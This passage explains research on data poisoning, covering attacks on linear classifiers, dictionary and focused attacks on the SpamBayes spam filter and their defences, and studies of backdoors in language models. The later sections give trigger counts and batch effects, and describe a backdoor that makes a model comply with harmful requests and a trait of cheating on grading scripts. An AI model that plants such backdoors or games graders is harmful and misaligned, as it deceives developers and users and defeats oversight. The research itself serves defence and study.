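Halder and colleagues also built a simplified regression model that they could solve exactly. Its clean data include rare, very large values, and the learner cuts off values above a certain level. A higher cutoff preserves more of the clean signal but gives the poison more influence. Even with the best cutoff for each poison share, the exponent depends on the amount of data per weight.

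If there are only a few examples per weight, most weights receive no poisoned examples, but a single one can move a weight far from its correct value. With ample data, every weight receives some poisoned examples, diluted by many clean ones. If 1% of the weights are off by 1 and the rest are correct, the average squared error is 0.01. If every weight is off by 0.01 instead, the average is only 0.0001.

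In the first case, the poison share ε determines how many weights are damaged, and the damage is proportional to ε for a given cutoff. In the second, it determines how badly each weight is damaged, and the poison's own contribution is proportional to ε². Both exponents fall when the learner adjusts its cutoff to the poison. For one setting of the tail, the predicted exponent is 0.5 in the first case, where there is little data per weight, and 1 in the second, where there is ample data. Halving the poison share then leaves 71% of the damage in the first case and 50% in the second. Simulations matched the predicted exponents.

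### Why 3% ruins one classifier and barely affects another

Even for the same learning method and the same share of poison, the damage depends heavily on the data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, added poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training set. They used four of the strongest known attacks and gave the attacker full knowledge of the data and the training method. The classifiers had no defences. These are the results of the best attack on a linear support vector machine:

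| Task | Rise in test error |
|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 6 or 9 | Under 4 points |
| Handwritten digits, 1 or 7 | Under 4 points |
| Photographs of dogs or fish (Dogfish) | About 9 points |
| Enron email, spam or legitimate | Over 30 points |

The four attacks did about equally well on most data sets, and the pattern was similar for logistic regression.

The initial error did not reliably show which data sets were vulnerable. Suya and colleagues removed the 3% of Enron messages closest to the decision boundary, which should make the task easier, and the attack still raised the error by more than 30 points. None of the attacks worked well on Adult, a collection of census records.

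Three properties largely explain why some data sets are easier to poison than others. A linear score depends only on an input's position along one line, so data sets can be compared by projecting their points onto a line. A data set is harder to poison if its classes are far apart on that line, if each class has little spread, and if the rules of the task don't allow very extreme poison points.

The first two properties determine how much harm a given shift does. Suppose two equally common classes have bell-shaped distributions, and poisoned data moves the threshold from 0 to 0.5.

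| Centres of the two classes | Standard deviation | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 0.5 | 2.3% | 8.0% |
| −1 and +1 | 0.2 | Almost 0 | 0.3% |
| −2 and +2 | 0.5 | 0.003% | 0.07% |

The same shift adds nearly 6 points in the first row but less than half a point in the others, because few inputs in those rows lie in the region that the threshold crosses.

The third property limits how far the poison can move the threshold. For example, a simple classifier might put its threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. If it has 500 clean examples of each class, with the negatives averaging −1 and the positives +1, and a poisoner adds 30 examples labeled positive at −1, the threshold moves by only 0.06. It moves by 0.31 if they are at −10, and by 0.59 if they are at −20. A support vector machine's penalty for a misclassified example also grows with the distance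 from the boundary, so an extreme point pulls harder on the weights. In the formula −εH⁻¹g, more extreme points allow a larger g.

The application often limits how extreme a poisoned point can be. If pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, for example, a poisoned image can't have a pixel value of 100. A defender can also filter out extreme points, though this removes some clean data too.

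By the counting argument, a learner that chose the linear classifier with the fewest disagreements would lose at most about 3 points to this amount of poison, given plenty of data. The damage on Enron is far greater. The excess comes from how the support vector machine responds to the poison, and possibly from having too little data.

Experiments with known attacks cannot show whether the digit data are resistant or the attacks were just not good enough. Suya and colleagues therefore worked out the best possible attack for classes with bell-shaped distributions and derived upper limits on the damage for other distributions. Their theory supports the explanation based on separation, spread and extreme points, but it covers only linear classifiers and attacks that add examples to raise the overall error.

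Their measure also understates how much some losses matter to a user. If poison raises a classifier's error from 1% to 4%, the increase is only three percentage points, but the classifier makes four times as many mistakes. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio of the two error rates might matter more where security is critical, and leave it for later work.

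## How could 1% of messages disable a Bayesian spam filter?

In 2006, Graham-Cumming reviewed the published poisoning attacks on spam filters and judged them "either impractical or defeatable". He also tried a new attack on a naive Bayes filter that retrained on every message it classified. He sent it extra spam whose bodies each contained a single random eight-letter word, to shrink the share of spam containing the usual spam words. It took 341,700 of these messages, or 100 for each ordinary spam message in the test, to lower the share of spam the filter caught from 99.8% to just under 97%.

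Two years later, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did far more damage with only 101 messages. When they added these to a training set of 10,000, SpamBayes misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. By the counting argument for malicious data, 1% of poison should lower accuracy by about one percentage point if the learner picks the classifier with the fewest disagreements with the training data. SpamBayes instead scores each word separately, so one message can change the score of every word it contains.

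### How SpamBayes scores a word

SpamBayes counts how many spam and legitimate messages contain each word. (It also counts other tokens, such as parts of the headers.) The raw score of a word w is

score(w) = share of spam containing w / (share of spam containing w + share of legitimate mail containing w)

A word with a score near 1 suggests spam, one near 0 suggests legitimate mail, and one at 0.5 suggests neither.

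Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages. A word that occurs in 10 of the spam messages and 500 of the legitimate ones has a score of 0.002/(0.002 + 0.1), or 0.02. Then 101 new spam messages arrive, all containing the word. It is now in 111 of 5,101 spam messages, a share of 0.022, and its score rises to 0.022/(0.022 + 0.1), or 0.18, which still counts as evidence of legitimate mail.

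A word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam starts with a score of 0. After the same 101 messages, it occurs in 2.0% of spam and 0.4% of legitimate mail, so its score rises to 0.83.

| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 |
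| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |

The attack adds about 0.02 to the share of spam messages that contain each word. That is small compared with the 0.1 share of legitimate messages that contain the common word, but five times the share that contain the rare one. A word that never appeared in spam before the attack now counts as evidence of spam if it appears in fewer than 99 legitimate messages.

As in the small filter, smoothing gives rare words some protection. SpamBayes mixes the raw score with a neutral starting value x:

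smoothed score = (s × x + N × raw score) / (s + N)

Here N is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets the weight of the starting value. If x is 0.5 and s is 1, a word that has occurred in one spam message and no others gets a score of 0.75 instead of 1. But the attack messages also raise N. The word from 20 legitimate messages now occurs in 121 messages, so smoothing barely changes its score, which is still 0.83.

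### From word scores to a verdict

To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, choosing those with scores furthest from 0.5 and skipping any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical test for pooling independent pieces of evidence. The filter multiplies the n word scores together and calculates H, the probability that n random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a smaller product. It then does the same with one minus each score, which gives S. The message score is

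(1 + H − S) / 2

If every word points to spam, H is close to 1 and S is close to 0, so the message score is close to 1. If every word points to legitimate mail, the score is close to 0. Conflicting evidence produces a score in the middle. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate up to a score of 0.15, spam above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

Take a legitimate message with ten scored words, some like the common word above (500 legitimate messages, 10 spam) and some like the rare one (20 legitimate messages, no spam). Before the attack, the message score is almost exactly 0 in any mixture. With the same smoothing as before, the attack changes it as follows:

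| Common words | Rare words | Message score after the attack | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.01 | Legitimate |
| 6 | 4 | 0.32 | Unsure |
| 2 | 8 | 0.94 | Spam |

A message made up of everyday words survives, while one full of names and technical terms ends up in the spam folder.

### The dictionary attack

Nelson and colleagues assumed that the attacker can send mail that the victim later trains on, and that the filter learns all of it as spam. They also assumed that the attacker controls the body of a message but not its headers. Careful labeling does not prevent the attack, because the attack messages really are spam.

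The attacker might want to block so much legitimate mail that the victim switches the filter off and sees all the spam. In SpamBayes, adding a word to an attack message does not change the scores of other words, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a future message if we ignore the rule that selects 150 words. An attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail therefore does best by including every possible word. Nobody can send such a message, so Nelson and colleagues simulated it. They also tested an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words in postings to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups.

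The researchers used a public collection of mail, prepared for the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference, that combines legitimate messages from the energy company Enron with added spam. They drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and divided them into ten parts. For each part, they trained the filter on the other nine, with and without attack messages, and then tested it on that part.

The 36% figure is for the Usenet list when attack messages made up 1% of the training set. The researchers later repeated the experiment, adding a shorter Usenet list, and got 37% for the original list. The table shows the later error rates, along with the size of each attack when it made up 2% of the messages.

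| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail misclassified at 1% | Words in the attack, relative to all clean mail, at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 96% | – |
| 90,000 most common on Usenet | 37% | 6.4 times |
| 25,000 most common on Usenet | 19% | 1.8 times |
| 98,568 from a dictionary | 18% | 7 times |

The dictionary was the longest of the real lists and did the least damage. It lacks the slang and common misspellings people use in their mail, and it contains many words hardly anyone uses. The 25,000 Usenet words did about as much damage as the dictionary with a quarter of the volume. Rare words are the easiest to turn into evidence of spam, but they only matter if they appear in the victim's future mail.

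### Does the 36% include "unsure" verdicts?

Nelson and colleagues don't say whether the 36% counts only legitimate mail labeled spam or also legitimate mail labeled "unsure". Their graph plots both measures for each attack. The 36% probably includes "unsure", since they regard that verdict on a legitimate message as nearly as bad as "spam".

Later figures from the same researchers support this reading. They repeated the attack on smaller training sets of about 1,000 messages, again with 1% poison, and reported each verdict separately:

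| Words in each attack message | Legitimate mail labeled legitimate | Labeled unsure | Labeled spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated) | 4.6% | 12% | 83% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Dictionary | 66% | 23% | 12% |

The larger experiment's figures very likely include both "unsure" and "spam". In the first row, the two together make up 95%, close to the 96% in the larger experiment, while "spam" alone is 83%.

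In the smaller test, more than half of the legitimate mail that the Usenet attack affected was marked "unsure" rather than spam, which made it easier to recover. But a filter that is unsure about 29% of legitimate mail saves its user little work, and the 24% that went to the spam folder is far too much.

### Was it really 1% of the data?

At 1% of the messages, the Usenet version of the attack contained roughly three quarters of all the words in the poisoned training set. At 2%, it contained 6.4 times as many words as all the clean mail together, so at 1% it contained about 3.2 times as many. Each attack message was about 300 times as long as an average clean message, which had just under 300 words.

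Nelson and colleagues point this out, but argue that the number of messages is the more visible feature. For an administrator who wants to know how many messages an attacker has to send, 101 is the right number. But the result does not show that SpamBayes would fail if 1% of its mail were hostile messages of ordinary length. Each of those messages could affect only a few hundred words, so the attacker would have to choose them well.

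### Blocking one particular message

An attacker who wants to block a single message can choose words likely to appear in it. In Nelson and colleagues' example, a contractor wants to keep a competitor's bid from reaching a client, so it sends the client spam containing the names of the competitor, its products and its employees. These words are likely to be rare in the client's other mail, so a modest number of messages can turn them into evidence of spam. The filter continues to work normally on everyday mail, and the client has little reason to suspect anything.

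The attacker doesn't need to know the whole message, because guessing one of its words correctly helps much more than missing one hurts. In the example with 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages that contain the rare word raise its score from 0 to 0.83. If they don't contain the common word, its score falls only from 0.0196 to 0.0192, because the total number of spam messages has grown slightly.

Nelson and colleagues tested this "focused attack" on 20 legitimate messages, using a training set of 5,000. With 300 attack messages and a 30% chance of guessing each word, they changed the verdict on 60% of the targets. With 100 attack messages and a 50% chance, they changed it on 32%. (They describe the 300 messages as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000, so one of these numbers must be wrong.)

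A month later, Barreno reported a revised experiment in which the attacker knew a fixed share of each target's words instead of guessing each word separately. Knowing half of the words and using 100 attack messages against a training set of 5,000, the attacker changed the filter's verdict on nearly all targets, up from 32%. A later account adds that the experiment used only targets with more than 100 words. Longer messages give the attacker more words to work with, which might explain much of the difference, but the researchers did not test the two changes separately.

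Both attacks make the filter block legitimate mail. *Misleading Learners* (2009), a book chapter by Nelson and colleagues, adds a third attack, which gets spam into the inbox. The attacker's messages have to enter the training set labeled as legitimate mail. That could happen if they contain ordinary text with no sales pitch and users don't bother to mark them as spam. The filter then learns to associate legitimate mail with header features that the attacker's later spam shares. This attack depends on labeling mistakes, so careful users can prevent it.

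### Rejecting harmful messages

Nelson and colleagues proposed two defences. The first, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each new message before the filter learns from it. It trains one small filter without the message and one with it, then compares their mistakes on labelled mail. If the message makes the filter much worse, RONI leaves it out of the training set.

In the first experiment, the researchers trained each small filter on 20 messages, half of them spam, and tested it on 50 others. They repeated the comparison with five random samples and averaged the results. With so few training messages, even one dictionary message has a large effect. A word that occurs in one of the ten legitimate messages and no spam has a smoothed score of 0.25. Adding one spam message that contains the word raises its score to 0.48, which is in the range that SpamBayes ignores. A dictionary message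 does this to thousands of words, so the filter loses much of its evidence for legitimate mail.

Each dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised by an average of at least 6.8. None of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between these two values caught all the dictionary messages without rejecting any ordinary spam. But with only 120 ordinary spam messages, the experiment could easily have missed a false alarm rate of 1% or 2%.

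In the researchers' later, larger test, RONI again caught every dictionary message, but it also rejected about 3% of ordinary mail. Without any attack, using RONI lowered the share of legitimate mail labeled correctly from 97% to 95%, but raised the share of spam labeled correctly from 80% to 87%. Testing every message also made training about 100 times slower in their unoptimised version. The researchers warned that RONI might reject a new kind of spam because it looks unlike earlier spam, even though this is the spam the filter most needs to learn about.

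RONI does not stop focused attacks, which damage the score of one future message, because the mail used for testing may contain nothing similar. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, RONI removed only a quarter of the attack messages in the later test. The share of targets that the filter labeled legitimate rose from 0% to 21%, so nearly four in five were still labeled "spam" or "unsure".

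### Moving the thresholds

The other defence keeps the poisoned messages in the training data and adjusts the thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9. A dictionary attack raises the scores of legitimate mail, but it tends to raise those of spam too. If the order of messages by score stayed the same, new thresholds could separate them as well as before, just as a lower threshold can correct for label noise that affects all messages of a class equally.

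Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the training set and used it to score the other half. For each possible threshold t, they counted two kinds of mistakes, spam messages that scored below t and legitimate messages that scored above it. Nearly all the mistakes are legitimate messages when t is low and spam when t is high. They set the lower threshold where spam made up 5% of the mistakes and the upper one where it made up 95%. They also tried 10% and 90%, which makes the "unsure" range narrower.

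The filter then never labeled legitimate mail as spam, and labeled only a moderate amount "unsure". But it labeled almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up just 1% of the training messages. The user would get their legitimate mail but would have to sort the spam by hand.

A likely reason is that the attack changes how messages rank by score. Scores rise sharply for legitimate mail with many rare words, as in the ten-word example, while ordinary spam already scores close to 1 and can barely rise. Some legitimate messages then score as high as spam. Keeping them out of the spam folder requires a very high upper threshold, and no threshold can separate them from spam with the same score.

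### Replies from people who worked on spam filters

Graham-Cumming's review describes a 2004 report by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who had already tried adding common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The share of blocked messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. They suggested that a filter should ignore common words, or move a word's score towards 0.5 if an outsider could guess the word. This would weaken a dictionary attack, but the filter would also lose the evidence those words provide.

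Justin Mason, one of the three, wrote to the SpamBayes mailing list soon after the 2008 paper appeared. In *interesting paper*, Mason (2008) pointed out the similarity to the earlier attack and said he had not seen spammers use it in the four years since. He still thought RONI might be worth implementing against the less targeted attacks. Van Gasse, a SpamBayes user, replied that he already did something like RONI by intuition when he trained the filter by hand.

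Mason also suggested limiting the number of words the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 5,000 words, an attacker would need 18 messages instead of one to cover the 90,000-word list once. Putting each word into 101 messages would take about 1,800 messages, or 15% of the enlarged training set. The limit would affect few legitimate messages, since fewer than 1% of those in the test collection exceeded it, although the collection lacks many of the original attachments. The limit would hardly affect a focused attack, which needs only the words of the one message it targets.

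BogoFilter and the learning part of SpamAssassin use much the same method as SpamBayes. But SpamAssassin combines it with other components, and Barreno expected that the overall effect on SpamAssassin might be small.

Mason's observation suggests that few spammers tried this kind of attack, though a focused attack would be hard to notice. Between 2006 and 2010, colleagues of the researchers received several messages that consisted of unrelated words and advertised nothing. Some contained long runs of rare words such as "bladderwort" and "chemisorb". The researchers suspected poisoning attempts, but they had not seen enough of these messages to affect a large commercial mail service.

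## Why can a few hundred examples change a model trained on billions of words?

Some poisoners plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a query contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted one in a language model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) by adding 250 documents to training data of 260 billion tokens, a poison share of 0.00016%. The same number of documents also worked on a model trained on less than a twentieth as much data.

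### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

An error about a common word has less effect as correct examples of that word accumulate. A trigger that never occurs in the clean data has no correct examples to offset the poisoned ones.

If a poisoner puts a made-up word into 19 messages that the small spam filter learns as legitimate, adding one to each count gives the word a likelihood ratio for spam of 1/20 and a weight of −3.00. For comparison, suppose the poisoner also inserts 19 copies of an ordinary word that occurs once per 10,000 words in both kinds of mail.

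| Words in each pile | Weight of the made-up word | Weight of the ordinary word |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −3.00 | −2.35 |
| 100,000 | −3.00 | −1.00 |
| 10,000,000 | −3.00 | −0.02 |

With a thousand times as much mail, the share that is poisoned falls from about 2% to 0.002%. The false evidence about the ordinary word then has almost no effect, but the made-up word counts as much as before.

The formula for small poison shares, −εH⁻¹g, leads to the same conclusion. If a weight acts only on the trigger, the loss on clean data without the trigger stays flat as that weight changes, so even a tiny share ε can move the weight a long way. Only the poison and any penalty on large weights determine where it stops.

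A neural network almost always processes a backdoor's trigger with weights it also uses for ordinary text, so training on clean text can disturb the backdoor by accident, though the size of the effect has to be measured by experiment.

### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much data and on twice as much. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 randomly placed poisoned documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

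The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which gives these shares at the standard amount of data:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

To test for the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue ordinary texts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the backdoor as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The backdoor failed with 100 documents, so the minimum for this behaviour is between 100 and 250.

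Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be 260 million tokens, about 600 times as many as Souly and colleagues used to poison it.

The larger models were also trained on more data, so the comparison across sizes doesn't separate the effects of model size and data. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. The runs with half and twice the data do separate the two effects, and the backdoor was about equally strong in them, but they cover only a fourfold range of data and the two smaller model sizes.

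The team also tested another backdoor, which makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from its halfway point and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. But planting the backdoor took more poisoned examples when many of them fell in the same batch, the group of examples used for one update. The researchers suspect that learning the backdoor takes a certain number of successive updates that include poisoned examples.

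In another test, Pythia was trained on batches made up entirely of poison after 35,000, 71,000 or 142,000 ordinary batches. Each time, about four poisoned batches were enough when the size of the updates was kept the same. Four batches contain about 4,000 examples, far more than 250, so the "near-constant" number holds only for a given behaviour and way of training.

Ordinary tests would not have revealed the backdoor. A poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on each of eight standard benchmarks.

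### Fine-tuning with fewer than a hundred examples

Developers usually follow pre-training with fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that turns the model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on data that included poisoned examples meant to make it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. They varied the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones. Without the trigger, the model continued to refuse.

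The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service. They needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to plant the language-switching backdoor with a success rate above 80%, whether the training set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the largest set, that is less than 0.1% of the examples.

More clean data slightly raised the number of poisoned examples needed. In the formula the researchers fitted to their fine-tuning results, that number grows roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of the total number of training examples. By the formula for GPT-3.5-turbo, a hundred times as much data raises the number needed for 80% success by only about 17%. The researchers warn that other formulas could fit almost as well, so this one may not hold for much larger data sets.

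The size of the updates mattered more than the amount of clean data. With 1,000 examples in total, the number needed to exceed 80% ranged from 20 with the largest updates to 90 with the smallest.

### Clean training afterwards

Clean data weakened the backdoor more when it came after the poison. When Souly and colleagues put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. The same amount of clean data mixed in with the poison had hardly any effect. This is likely because the model keeps relearning the backdoor when poison is mixed in, while a long run of clean updates gradually overwrites the weights the backdoor depends on.

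In Pythia, the language-switching backdoor weakened more slowly and was still partly effective after at least 1,700 further steps of clean pre-training. The backdoor weakened at different rates in models where its success rate had started near 100%, so a test right after poisoning does not show how long a backdoor will last.

Training against the behaviour itself worked much faster. The team taught the poisoned models to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples lowered the attack's success rate to below 30%, and a similar treatment brought Pythia's close to zero. This method requires knowing which behaviour to train against, but not the trigger.

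Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training would survive the full safety training of a commercial model. They describe earlier evidence as inconclusive. In one study, gibberish backdoors survived later training, but most backdoors for harmful requests didn't. In another, backdoors lasted better in larger models, but the researchers had planted them after pre-training.

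The two pre-training behaviours, gibberish and a change of language, are also simple and fairly harmless. A backdoor that makes a model carry out a complicated plan might need many more examples. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models have. The researchers extrapolate from the sizes they tested and expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because the number of poisoned examples required barely grows while a larger data set gives an attacker more places to insert them.

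### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

These experiments show how much poison defeats ordinary training, but a better method might withstand more. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, propose a limit for every possible method. Let N be the size of the training set, and let n be the smallest number of clean examples from which the best learner can reliably classify a particular input. According to the conjecture, no defence can guarantee the right answer for that input against more than about

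N / n

poisoned examples, up to a constant factor. If it takes 500 clean examples to learn to recognise a certain road sign, a training set of 50,000 can tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned ones. If a harder sign takes 5,000, the limit is on the order of ten.

If N/n of the N examples in a training set are poisoned, a random sample of n examples contains one poisoned example on average. Intuitively, a learner that needs n examples therefore can't count on finding a large enough clean sample.

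The conjecture assumes an adversary who knows the distribution of the clean data and can add or remove examples. It applies only to learners that depend on their data, which excludes a program that always answers "stop sign". Such a program needs no examples to classify a stop sign correctly, and no poison can change its answer.

The filter had to choose between two rules that gave different labels to only 5% of the messages, so a learner needs about 20 clean messages to expect one that distinguishes the rules. For a set of 1,000 messages, the limit N/n is therefore 1,000/20 = 50, which is also the number of labels an adversary would have to change to make the other rule look correct.

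Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this argument for any pair of distributions. They also prove the conjecture for three kinds of classification problem. In one, each of m inputs has a label unrelated to the others, so the learner can only memorise the labels. The learner needs a number of clean examples proportional to m, and poisoning a share of the data proportional to 1/m defeats any defence. The conjecture remains unproven for most real tasks.

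The conjecture is also hard to apply because, as Suya and colleagues note, n is usually unknown and difficult to determine. They add that it can greatly overestimate the power of an attacker who can only add examples and wants to raise the overall error rate.

### Does the conjecture fit a near-constant count?

For a fixed n, the conjecture allows a model's tolerance for poison to grow in proportion to its training data, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to poison the model at every size. For 250 to be the limit each time, n would have to grow about 22-fold from the smallest model's data to the largest's. Neither paper makes this comparison, and its result depends on what n means for a query that contains the trigger.

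Suppose a learner can learn the right response to a phrase only from examples that contain it, as in the memorisation problem. If a fraction f of the clean documents contains the phrase, n is about 1/f. The limit N/n is then about fN, the number of clean documents that contain the phrase. For a phrase in ten clean documents, the limit is on the order of ten, however much other text there is, which fits the finding that the total amount of data hardly matters. But for a phrase that never occurs in the clean documents, the limit would be close to zero, and 100 poisoned documents should have been more than enough. Either what the models had learned from other text gave them some resistance, or the poison was much less effective than it could have been.

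Alternatively, the best learner might work out from ordinary text that a meaningless phrase should change nothing, as most human readers would. In that case, n is modest and the limit grows with the data. The conjecture would then allow a defence that withstands far more than 250 poisoned documents in 260 billion tokens, and ordinary training would fall short of that defence. An earlier result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, which Wang and colleagues cite, gives this possibility some support. It suggests that an attack is defendable if the poison count grows more slowly than the data set, a condition that a constant count meets.

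The near-constant count is compatible with the second reading of the conjecture, and perhaps with the first. It doesn't show whether the conjecture is true, because Souly and colleagues tested ordinary training, whereas the conjecture is about the best possible defence.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data made some backdoors much stronger. The title refers to the homeopathic belief, unsupported by reliable evidence, that diluting a remedy makes it more powerful.

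Their simplest experiment used a small neural network that could already recognise handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in the corner and the wrong label, 7. The training set also contained 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. They then added the patch to new images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 and counted how often the network called them 7.

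| Clean images added | Patched 5, 6, 8 and 9 classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 images of 0 to 4 | 60.5% |
| 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 | 6.2% |

Longer training can't explain the rise, because every run had the same number of steps. The network trained on each poisoned image about 38 times with no added images and about eight times with 9,000 added.

After training without the added images, the network classified 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even when they had no patch. It had mostly learned that the digits 0 to 4 are sevens, a rule that fits the poisoned images just as well as "the patch means seven". The added clean images of 0 to 4 contradict the first rule but not the second. Training on them therefore corrected the network's answers on ordinary digits and made the patch a more general trigger.

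### The effect in language models

Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. One experiment used subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs that have no visible connection to that trait. The researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to answer in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for prompts that contained the name Michael. A fresh copy trained on these lists never answered ordinary questions in German. When they added 100,000 lists from the same model without the German instruction, the trained copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names.

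The added data lengthened the training in this experiment, but training on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4% German.

A second experiment, which had no teacher model, used poisoned examples containing outdated bird names from a 19th-century book. The trait was a tendency to answer like someone from that century. Adding 20,000 clean examples to 600 poisoned ones raised the share of such answers from about 8% to 72% on prompts with the trigger. These figures are probably too high, because another language model graded the answers and accepted too many. When a person checked 220 answers that the grader had accepted in a related set of runs, only 55.5% showed a coherent 19th-century character.

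In the third experiment, which involved a harmful trait, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on small tasks, always under an instruction to care only about passing the grading script. Developers train with such instructions to keep a model from cheating when the instruction is absent. After training on these examples alone, Qwen3-8B gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of general questions under the instruction, compared with 4.3% before training. When the poisoned examples made up 20% of a training set of the same size, the figure rose to 15.7%, though under a normal instruction it stayed at 4.5%. Testing only a model trained entirely on poisoned examples would have missed most of this increase.

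### The regression account

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the trigger always appears together with the task, such as continuing a list of numbers. The data therefore can't show whether the trait belongs to the task or to the trigger. Let t be the strength with which the model links the trait to the task, and s the strength with which it links it to the trigger. If the clean examples use exactly the same task, training minimises

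p(t + s − 1)² + kt² + at² + cs²

where p is the number of poisoned examples and k the number of clean ones. The first term is smallest when the two links together fully account for the trait. The second penalises linking the trait to the task, because the clean examples contain the task without the trait. The last two keep the model close to its original state. The constant c is much larger than a because the trigger is a small part of the prompt, so using it requires a larger change to the model. The solution is

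s = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + k))

With 5,000 poisoned examples, and with the values a = 50 and c = 1,500 that the researchers chose for illustration, the links are:

| Clean examples | Link to the task | Link to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

Without clean data, the easiest way for the model to fit its training examples is to link the trait to the task. The trait then hardly ever appears in answers to ordinary questions, which don't involve that task, even when they contain the trigger. With clean examples, that link fits the data poorly, so the model links the trait to the trigger instead.

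To provide a contrast, the clean data therefore have to resemble the poisoned examples in everything except the trigger and the trait. The full formula multiplies k by a similarity between 0 and 1, so unrelated data add nothing. The experimental results are mostly consistent with this. When the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions and answers, the German disappeared. In the cheating experiment, general instructions raised the rate of misaligned answers only to 9.7%, and mathematics problems had no effect. The trigger was also necessary. Without names in the prompts, the model never answered in German, even in settings where the rate had been above 90%.

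The formula may also explain why the amount of clean data made so little difference in Souly and colleagues' results. As k grows, s approaches 1/(1 + c/p), which depends on the number of poisoned examples but not on the amount of clean data. Nearly all pre-training text is clean, so it may already provide enough contrast, and adding more would then change little. Neither team tested this explanation.

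### How many poisoned examples were needed

Adding clean data did not make up for having too few poisoned examples. With 100,000 clean number lists and 400 poisoned ones in its training data, Qwen3-8B never answered in German. It did so 18% of the time with 500 poisoned lists and 72% of the time with 5,000. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller open model from Google, needed a few thousand poisoned lists.

The minimum of about 500 poisoned lists also depends on the batch size. It applies to batches of 128, which contained 0.64 poisoned lists on average. With batches of 64 or fewer, 500 poisoned lists had no effect. Doubling the number of clean lists to 200,000 also nearly eliminated the German, so dilution eventually weakened the poison. But with 1,500 poisoned lists, the backdoor still worked among 400,000 clean ones.

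Gemma began to learn the backdoor from about 50,000 poisoned lists alone, and with 200,000 it always answered in German when a prompt contained the trigger. The regression model explains neither this nor the effect of batch size.

### How far the two findings extend

Clarke and colleagues repeated some of their experiments. In a second set of runs, with newly generated number lists, the German rate still rose and then fell as the poison share increased, but at a 30% share it was 37% instead of 59%. They also had Claude, Anthropic's language model, reproduce all the results from their written descriptions, which is more a check on the descriptions than an independent replication. Apart from the digit classifier, they tested only two small language models, mostly by training a small set of added weights, and they did not test pre-training.

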